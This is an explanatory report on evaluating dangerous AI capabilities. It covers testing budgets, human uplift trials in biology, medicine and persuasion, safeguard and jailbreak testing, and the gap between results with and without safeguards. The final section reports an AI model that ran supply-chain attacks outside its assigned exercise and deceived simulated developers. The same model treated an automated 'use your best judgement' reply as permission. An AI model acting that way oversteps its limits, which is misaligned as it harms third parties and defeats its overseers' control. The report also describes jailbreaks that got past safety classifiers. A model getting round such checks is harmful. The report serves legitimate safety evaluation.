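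Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show what the weaker kind of claim would need in *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Their template starts from the claim that a model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer identifies ways the model could contribute to an attack, chooses test tasks to represent them, specifies the test conditions, and presents the results. Critics can then see which step they disagree with. The template does not refute Barnett and Thiergart, because an untested method might still work.

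The inference from test tasks to the real danger is particularly fragile. It works if the test is easier than the real attack and requires the same skills, since a model that fails the easier version should fail the harder one. But a test can also contain an obstacle unrelated to those skills. Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, AISI's cyber range for industrial systems, because it got stuck in sections with ordinary office technology. AISI points out that this doesn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. A newer version of the model later completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

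Zero Energy also shows that forecasts of inability can be wrong. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt they completed. Sol's failures are evidence about Sol under those conditions, but they were a poor guide to the next model and don't show what Sol could do with better tools or a human directing it.

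Google DeepMind has proposed that testers should work as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as a motivated attacker would, a standard close to the one in the European code. This replaces the claim that nobody could elicit a dangerous capability with a narrower claim about such an attacker. Testers have some advantages over that attacker, such as knowing how the company trained the model.

Attackers are numerous and have more time than testers. A company may test for a few weeks, while attackers can use the model for years. If 1,000 groups each had an independent 1% chance of finding a method that works, at least one would almost certainly find it, and that group might publish it. Matching the effort of one typical attacker is therefore not enough when methods spread easily. Testers should try to match the best method that the attacker they are concerned about could build or copy while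 the company relies on the result.

### When to stop testing

If testers stop because they ran out of ideas or budget, readers have little reason to believe a negative result. AISI is working on what it calls minimum informative budgets, by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing with more computation.

McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of this kind of growth. If $y(B)$ is the score at the largest budget tested, $B$, the recent rate of improvement is

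$$g = \frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

They describe growth as weak if $g$ is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models they tested on their set of hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and three of the five they tested on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million. The other two levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one.

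A model's score can stay flat as its token budget grows, even when the larger budget helps it get further through a task. If testers of The Last Ones had counted only completed attacks, every model would have scored zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, and the testers might have stopped before 30 million. Counting completed steps would have shown them that the models were still making progress.

Irregular has suggested another guide, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It usually falls at first as the budget grows, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget that minimizes it is a sensible choice for estimating what an attack would cost. But the cost per success is undefined if no attempt succeeds, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop in the cases where they want to claim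 that a model can't do the task.

A stopping rule for such a claim would have to specify, before the test starts:

- The claim itself, including the task, the attacker, the success rate that would cause concern, and how long the claim should hold.
- The largest budget per attempt, how testers divide the total between long and repeated attempts, and how many attempts they make.
- How little improvement counts as a plateau, using partial progress as well as completed tasks, and over how large a range of budgets.
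- The preparation, including the information about the target, the kinds of fine-tuning, the hours of expert work on scaffolds, and how many independent teams must fail.
- How to score cheating, refusals and signs that the model is deliberately holding back.
- A check on the method, such as whether the same team can recover an ability that someone else has hidden in a similar model. This gives at least a rough estimate of $m$.
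- The events that reopen the question, such as a better public scaffold, a new version of the model, or a large fall in the price of tokens.

A lower price per token lets an attacker do more with the same money. Suppose a company tests up to $1,000 per attempt because the attacker in its threat model has that much to spend. If the price per token then falls by 90%, the attacker can afford ten times as many tokens, and the original test covers only the first tenth of them.

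## Trials with human users and human targets

In most of the tests so far, a system worked alone after its first instruction. But many of the misuses that worry governments also depend on a person, such as a beginner who has to do laboratory work with a chatbot's advice, or a voter whom a chatbot tries to persuade. Researchers need trials with people to measure these risks.

### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

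*Uplift* is how much better people do with the AI than the same kind of people do with a stated alternative, the *baseline*. It is the human counterpart of subtracting what an attacker could achieve without the model. If $p_1$ is the success rate with the AI and $p_0$ the success rate with the baseline, uplift can be a difference or a ratio:

$$D = p_1 - p_0 \qquad\qquad U = \frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Suppose that people attempt a biology task with these success rates, all invented:

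| | Internet search | Last year's model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| Trained biologists | 50% | 65% | 75% |

Compared with internet search, the new model gives beginners an uplift of 8 percentage points (a ratio of 5) and biologists an uplift of 25 points (a ratio of 1.5). Beginners therefore seem the greater concern if uplift is measured as a ratio, but biologists do if it is measured as a difference. Compared with last year's model, the same new model gives beginners an uplift of only 2 points (a ratio of 1.25).

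To estimate how many more attempts would succeed, we multiply the difference in success rates by the number of people who try. With 1,000 beginners and 10 biologists, the new model adds 80 successes among the beginners and 2.5 among the biologists. The ratio is more useful when the real task includes an extra obstacle that the AI doesn't help with. If only one person in ten gets past that obstacle, the beginners' rates fall to 0.2% and 1%, so the difference shrinks from 8 points to 0.8, but the ratio is still 5. Readers can't calculate both measures unless a report gives both success rates rather than only "5x uplift".

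Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper from the research institute RAND, counts any improvement in human performance from access to AI. AISI has used the word for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvements between versions of a model, which need not involve people.

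### Testing the person and the AI together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making "harmful capability uplift" a standard safety measure. They want every trial to have at least three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. If $H$, $A$ and $HA$ are the results in these conditions, the uplift ratio is $HA/H$. They also define a "synergy" ratio, which compares the combination with whichever part does better alone:

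$$S = \frac{HA}{\max(H, A)}$$

For example, if people succeed 10% of the time, the AI 60% and the two together 40%, uplift is 4 but synergy is only 0.67. The AI quadruples these people's success rate, but they would succeed more often by leaving the task to it. A trial can show this only if it also tests the AI alone.

If nobody in the baseline group succeeds, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the AI has given people an ability they lacked, which deserves the highest scrutiny. That is reasonable if the true baseline is zero, but a small trial can't establish that it is. If all ten people in a control group fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and a single lucky success in the AI group would make the observed ratio infinite.

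Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that a ratio makes results comparable across tasks with different scoring systems. This works for success rates but not for points on a marking scheme. Suppose plans score 20 points without the AI and 50 with it, a ratio of 2.5. If the marker adds 20 points to every plan for legibility, the scores become 40 and 70 and the ratio drops to 1.75.

Their statistical advice is better. Since missing a real danger costs more than a false alarm, a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, for which they suggest a ratio of 5. A company that wants to claim there is no worrying uplift should show that the effect lies within limits it set in advance, and not merely that it failed to find a significant difference. (The ratio of 5 can't be a universal standard, because people who already succeed more than 20%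 of the time can't improve fivefold.)

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study report, takes nearly the opposite view. It recommends describing in detail how people use the AI instead of running formal hypothesis tests, partly on the grounds that nobody currently needs a single yes-or-no answer from such studies. But companies do use them to make decisions. For example, Anthropic's trials contributed to its choice of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. Detailed description can explain why people failed, but supporting a claim that a model helps little also requires an estimate of how much it helps.

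### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial near Boston from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

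All 153 participants had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no protocols, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

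The main outcome that Hong and colleagues registered in advance was completing all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely.

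The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gain was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. However, excluding people who attended fewer sessions weakens the protection that random assignment gives against other differences between the groups.

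Because so few people finished the central sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered one. The model estimates that AI access makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit. For the central sequence, the estimate is 1.3 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

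The results for partial progress were similar. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on every step except the final step of assembling DNA. AI may therefore have helped people start and get further without helping many of them finish within eight weeks.

Hong and colleagues describe their trial as underpowered, meaning too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But it was large enough by Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, because it would almost certainly have detected a fivefold uplift, which would have meant about 25 successes in the AI group instead of 4. The trial is good evidence that these models didn't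 give these novices a fivefold uplift on the whole sequence, but poor evidence about whether they gave a twofold one.

### What the result means for later models

The trial's result can't show that later models are safe. The trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and newer ones, including GPT-5, arrived only in its last weeks. Models have since improved on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult written questions about laboratory problems. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored about 54%, while experts average about 22%. A newer model might avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back in 2025, and people are also getting more practice with AI.

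It doesn't show that they are dangerous either, because the estimate of 1.4 is compatible with no effect. Higher test scores don't settle whether they are dangerous. A co-author of the trial points out in a post published by METR that o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The participants could use o3, and the measured benefit was still small at best. Another large rise in written scores might produce much more uplift in the laboratory or, again, very little.

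The set-up was also easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants got a working laboratory, materials and simplified versions of some tasks, none of which a real beginner would have. But they couldn't ask an expert, study at home or continue after eight weeks. The trial also tested only novices, so it provides no estimate for the trained biologists in the invented table, whose success rate could rise by more percentage points than the novices'.

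Even a clear uplift wouldn't increase risk by the same factor. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is a judgement, not a measurement, but a smaller rise in risk makes sense because many outbreaks would not depend on a novice with a chatbot.

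### Novices at a computer

Measured effects have been much larger in trials that end with a written answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only internet search, while others could also consult several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

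The study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, so it compares $p/(1-p)$ in the two groups, where $p$ is accuracy, rather than $p$ itself. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, a ratio of about three and a half. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, above the experts' 22%.

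The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice work, alternating between the two conditions over two months. They gave many answers, but ten people are a small sample of those who might misuse a model. They could also have carried what they learned with AI into the questions they answered without it, which would make the measured uplift too small.

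On a long virology task, the novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it (53% versus 58%). Zhang and colleagues suggest this happened because they gave all participants the key scientific paper, so the people without AI no longer had to find it. If so, this is a real case of uplift disappearing because the baseline improved. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the improved baseline may not fully explain the result.

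The models alone often beat the novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49% and the novices with AI scored 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, the assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found questions from that exam online, which may explain some of the novices' advantage.

### Trials by developers

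AI companies have run similar trials on written tasks and reported some of them in system cards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial, though Vaccaro and colleagues also list earlier ones by OpenAI and Meta. In the Anthropic trial, two groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

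Groups this small can give unstable results. Vaccaro and colleagues' table includes two Anthropic trials of this task that involved Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the first, people with the model scored 2.1 times as high as the control group, a significant difference. In the second, the ratio was 1.5 for the same model, which was not significant, and 2.5 for Opus 4. The table also lists ratios of 0.94 for 15 teams planning attacks and 1.15 for an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, neither significant. These trials used other models, tasks and marking schemes, so their ratios aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

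The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more recent virology trial. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview seems to have helped participants most, but they also made fewer errors with the older Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.6, so chance or differences between participants may well have moved these averages by about a point. Because the figures only compare the models with each other, they can't show how much any of them added to internet search.

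### Why written tasks and laboratory work disagree

A simple model shows how the same AI can have a large effect on written test results and almost none on laboratory results. Let $k$ be the probability that a person works out a correct plan, and $h$ the probability that they can carry out a correct plan by hand. If the two are independent, the success rate in the laboratory is $kh$, while a written test measures only $k$.

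Suppose that $k$ is 20% with internet search and 80% with AI, so uplift on the written test is fourfold. If $h$ is 10%, the laboratory success rates are 2% and 8%. Uplift is still fourfold, but a trial would need about 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Now suppose that eight weeks of reading and watching videos raises the internet group's $k$ to 70%. The success rates become 7% and 8%, and a trial would need about 11,000 people per group to detect the small uplift that remains. These figures are invented, but both mechanisms probably operated in Hong and colleagues' trial. Few people in either group finished, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

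The models also gave worse advice in the laboratory trial than one might expect from their test scores. They often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but they asked for the right ones about as often. The models were more useful for cell culture, where participants mainly needed standard step-by-step instructions.

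Experts write the questions in most benchmarks, so the questions contain the right technical terms and relevant details. Novices have to decide what to ask, and may not recognise a wrong answer. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo, although photos of an experiment could have helped a model diagnose a problem. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at cell culture. This is only weak evidence that heavy use doesn't help, because people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

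### What users lose between the question and the answer

A medical study shows the user's contribution more clearly because it also tests the AI alone and has a much larger sample. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to name possible causes and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website.

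Given the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group was just as good at choosing an action and significantly better at naming conditions. For naming conditions, the models' uplift was therefore negative, and synergy was at most about 0.36.

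In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, well below their score when they had the full description. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's opening message left out important information, and the person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. People also often failed to pass on the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

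The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the right advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition. People listed only 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right.

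Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer therefore can't assume that a simulation will show what real users would achieve.

The three models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions and depend less on what the user volunteers. Still, the result suggests that a test that gives the model a perfect description of the problem may greatly overstate a beginner's ability to carry out a dangerous task with the model's advice. It would overstate an expert's ability less, and a system that carries out a computer attack by itself doesn't have to communicate its answer to a user.

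### Persuasion depends on the person being persuaded

A persuasion experiment measures a change in the person the chatbot is talking to. A chatbot can write a good argument without a reader, but whether it can persuade someone depends on what that person already believes, how long they will listen and what would otherwise have influenced them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. Researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities ran four studies between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.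 A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Ordinary members of the public could earn a £10 bonus for a top-10% performance, while the four best persuaders in each of the other groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and did eight hours of paid research. These were the results:

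| Human persuaders | Shift relative to control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from comparing the coached debaters with the AI in their own study, while the others come from three studies pooled together. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

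The AI's lead depended heavily on the format. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They attribute its advantage to the number of factual claims it could make, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Because the limits changed both length and speed, the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does show that a messaging service with a tight length limit could make the same model considerably less persuasive.

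The AI's lead over human persuaders also varied with the target. It was 8.7 points among people who started with relatively low agreement and 3.7 among those who already agreed more, who also had less room to increase their agreement. It was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. Still, the AI was ahead on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in nearly every group of people the researchers examined, so its advantage did not depend on one unusually receptive audience.

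The fourth study measured behaviour instead of opinions. After a conversation, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, which is the ratio of the two increases, not of the total amounts people gave. If the control group had given a hypothetical 40 pence, the totals would be 61.3 pence for the AI and 46.6 pence for the canvassers, a ratio of 1.3. The canvassers' effect was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, so the difference of 14.7 pence is a firmer result than the ratio.

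Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Someone who wants to influence a vote next week would draw very different conclusions from this experiment than someone who wants to change political beliefs for years.

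The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes in the policy conversations, whereas a real campaigner first has to get people's attention. The platform prevented people from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. This kept AI-written messages out of the human groups, but it may have slowed human persuaders who would normally use prepared answers. The study compares AI with strangers who type, and a friend or someone persuading in person might do better.

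### Substitute tasks, practice and outdated models

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus or defraud a pensioner, so they use substitutes, such as a harmless virus or a charity appeal. This adds uncertainty, because people may give more readily to a children's charity than to a fraudster, or follow laboratory instructions more carefully when nothing dangerous is involved.

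Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks, and relying only on substitutes that pass. Their standard is unclear. In their main proposal, they ask for an $R^2$ above 0.25, meaning that results on the substitute account for at least a quarter of the variation in results on the other task. In an appendix, they accept a correlation of 0.25, which is an $R^2$ of only about 0.06. For the most harmful tasks, nobody can run the final comparison, so researchers would have to assume that a relationship found among safe tasks still holds for harmful ones.

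Users can also become more skilled with experience. Four hours of training, as in Hong and colleagues' trial, may leave people far less skilled than a criminal who has used AI daily for a year. Practice doesn't always help, as the coached debaters found, and the novices in the laboratory trial became less convinced over time that AI was helping them. Even so, a trial measures users at one level of experience, and a fair description of its result should state that level.

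The models tested can be out of date by the time the results are published. Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024 and published in February 2026, and Hong and colleagues took about six months from the last session to publication. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a formula to predict the uplift of new models from benchmark scores, and running new human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. This would save time, but there are too few good trials to fit the formula reliably. The approach also assumes that benchmark scores track what people achieve with the models, but the two were largely uncorrelated in Bean and colleagues' study.

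A cheaper precaution is to include an older model in each new trial. If people do better with the new model than with the old one in the same trial, a change in the participants or the marking can't easily explain the difference. Anthropic's trials included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this way. Its ratio of 1.5 in the second trial was a reason to doubt the earlier figure of 2.1.

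## Tests with different safeguards, permissions and defences

Testers can change three things around a model: safeguards, permissions and defences. Safeguards limit what the system will release to a user. Permissions limit what the system may reach, such as files, accounts or the internet. Defences are obstacles at the target, such as antivirus software or a security team. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices used models with the companies' safety classifiers switched off, so the results apply to people who have got past those classifiers, not to ordinary customers.

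A system that can write a working exploit may still do no damage because a filter blocks the exploit, the system has no route to the target, or the target's staff disconnect the infected machine. These cases look identical in a report that counts only successful attacks, even though removing the filter would probably make damage more likely only in the first case.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

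In June 2026, Anthropic released a single model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners who defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both have the same weights. Fable 5 has extra classifiers that react to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building frontier AI. Anthropic's launch post describes Mythos 5 as the same model with safeguards lifted "in some areas", so it still has some protections.

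For cybersecurity, a probe monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. If a conversation is blocked in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a replacement model.

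The system card covers several versions, and their results answer different questions:

| Tests | Version tested | What the results help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber benchmarks | Mythos 5 with safeguards off | What an approved partner or a thief with the weights could do |
| Expert red-teaming and trials with people in biology and chemistry | An earlier "helpful-only" version, without harmlessness safeguards | What the model could do for someone who had removed its refusals |
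| Jailbreaking attempts | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | How much work it takes to get past the safeguards |
| A standard set of harmful requests | Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | What a user gets by simply asking |

Safeguards can be removed to different degrees. The helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic didn't directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be similar.

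The safeguards matter much more on some cyber tasks than on others. In a test of exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. In CyberGym, where the model has to reproduce a known vulnerability from a description, the figures were 83.8% and 78.1%. If Fable 5's classifiers always hand these tasks over to Opus 4.8, they eliminate about 90% of the successes on the Firefox test but only about 7% on CyberGym.

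Anthropic did not publish cyber benchmark scores for Fable 5. It inferred that they would be nearly identical to Opus 4.8's because the classifiers fired consistently during the tests. On ExploitBench, for example, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. This is good evidence about users who don't try to hide what they are doing, but much weaker evidence about someone who splits an attack into innocent-looking pieces.

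The extra classifiers also cover only certain subjects. On the standard set of harmful requests, without a system prompt, 96.9% of Fable 5's responses were harmless, compared with 97.1% of Mythos 5's. The difference is within the margin of error, so Fable 5 is not noticeably safer overall.

### Attempts to break the safeguards

A jailbreak may fail because the safeguards worked or because the model could not do the task anyway. To avoid this ambiguity, Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. An automated attacker tried to get each model to do them, and it had up to 400 turns and could backtrack when blocked. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

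Human attackers did somewhat better. AISI found a jailbreak for single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the system to carry out several steps of an attack. When Fable 5 was released, AISI was still testing and had not reliably got the system to complete a long attack. Another partner tried 30 public jailbreaks, and none got Fable 5 to comply with a single harmful request. The safeguards therefore stopped public methods, but specialists could develop a new one quickly.

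Anthropic also reports that about 100,000 attempts in a public contest produced two jailbreaks for particular tasks and none that worked across most tasks. The contest used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and participants couldn't automate their attacks through the programming interface or go back after a block.

Even two successes in 100,000 attempts can matter, because an attacker who finds a jailbreak can reuse and share it until the company repairs the safeguard. The time and skill needed for the first success are therefore more informative than the success rate per attempt. Trajectory Labs, an outside team, needed five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak so that it could exploit a Firefox vulnerability using Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says only that it expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

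### Why both kinds of result are necessary

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards. They say the earlier results show how dangerous the model could be if the safeguards fail, while the later ones show whether the safeguards work. A weak model can look safe even with poor safeguards, but the same safeguards would be inadequate for a more capable successor.

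A simple formula shows what goes missing if a company publishes only one result. Let $u$ be the success rate without safeguards, $f$ the success rate when the safeguards work, and $b$ the probability that a user gets past them. The user's overall success rate is

$$P = b\,u + (1-b)\,f$$

On the Firefox test, $u$ is 88.4%, and $f$ is about 8.8% if Opus 4.8 takes over. If $b$ is 5%, the user succeeds about 12.8% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the 5% comes from the automated attacker, which worked on different tasks. A much weaker model with no safeguards could also score 12.8%. If someone publishes a reliable jailbreak, $b$ approaches 1 and Fable 5's users would succeed almost 88% of the time, while the weaker model's score would stay the same.

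Bowen and colleagues tested four older models to demonstrate their proposal. GPT-4o and o1 had similar scores on a test of chemistry knowledge, each answering 70–75% of the questions correctly. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% of them and o1 with fewer than 15%.

The researchers acknowledge most of the demonstration's limits. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. Their risk thresholds were arbitrary. A model can also comply with a request and give a wrong answer, so compliance doesn't show that the help was useful.

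Bowen and colleagues also want government institutes to be able to test models without safeguards. AISI now does this for some models. It says it aims to reproduce the conditions a capable human attacker would work in, including internet access, and it switches off the developers' cyber classifiers.

### When the weights leave the company

If a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without the company's filters and fine-tune it to stop refusing. In the formula, $b$ is then close to 1 for anyone with enough skill and computing power. The relevant test is therefore of the model without safeguards, after whatever further training the attacker could do. A test of Fable 5's classifiers would be almost irrelevant to a decision about publishing its weights. The company also can't recall downloaded copies, so the test result has to remain valid for years as tools improve.

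Some safeguards remain in place when a model's weights are released. For example, a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective for open-weight protein models, but would not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Filtering may prevent a model from acquiring an ability that a refusal might only mask, but in either case an attacker with the weights can train the model further.

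Theft has a similar effect, though for fewer people. Anthropic judges that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not currently think such states are prioritising this. The results for the helpful-only version and Mythos 5 matter most for assessing this kind of attacker, even though the public can only use Fable 5.

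Safeguards on one company's model also protect less when other companies publish comparable models. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, according to Help Net Security. If so, safeguards on the best closed models delay attackers' access to the capability by several months, which gives defenders time to repair their software.

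### Attacks that nobody requested

In September 2026, AISI reported a test of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off. The model's task was a security exercise in a simulated environment. In 29.2% of runs, it also completed a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) against targets outside the exercise. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks involved deceiving simulated software developers and affected no real systems.

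The 29.2% mixes capability with propensity:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempted})$$

A model that attempts the attack in 30% of runs and nearly always succeeds would get about the same score as one that attempts it every time and succeeds in 29% of runs. GPT-5.5 could have scored zero because it stayed within its instructions or because it wasn't skilled enough to finish the attack. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by counting attempts and also giving each model the same attack as an authorised task in the simulation. If GPT-5.5 succeeded when authorised, lack of skill couldn't explain its score of zero.

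Some evidence suggests that propensity explains a lot. After AISI made it clearer in the instructions that only local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed such attacks only occasionally. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports in a blog post that clearer rules reduced out-of-scope runs from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. The first figure is 12%, not 29.2%, so it probably comes from a different version of the test. If MindStudio's figures are right, changing the instructions cut the rate by a factor of 30, although the model's skill presumably stayed the same.

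Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A different reply, such as a plain "no", might have produced a much lower attack rate.

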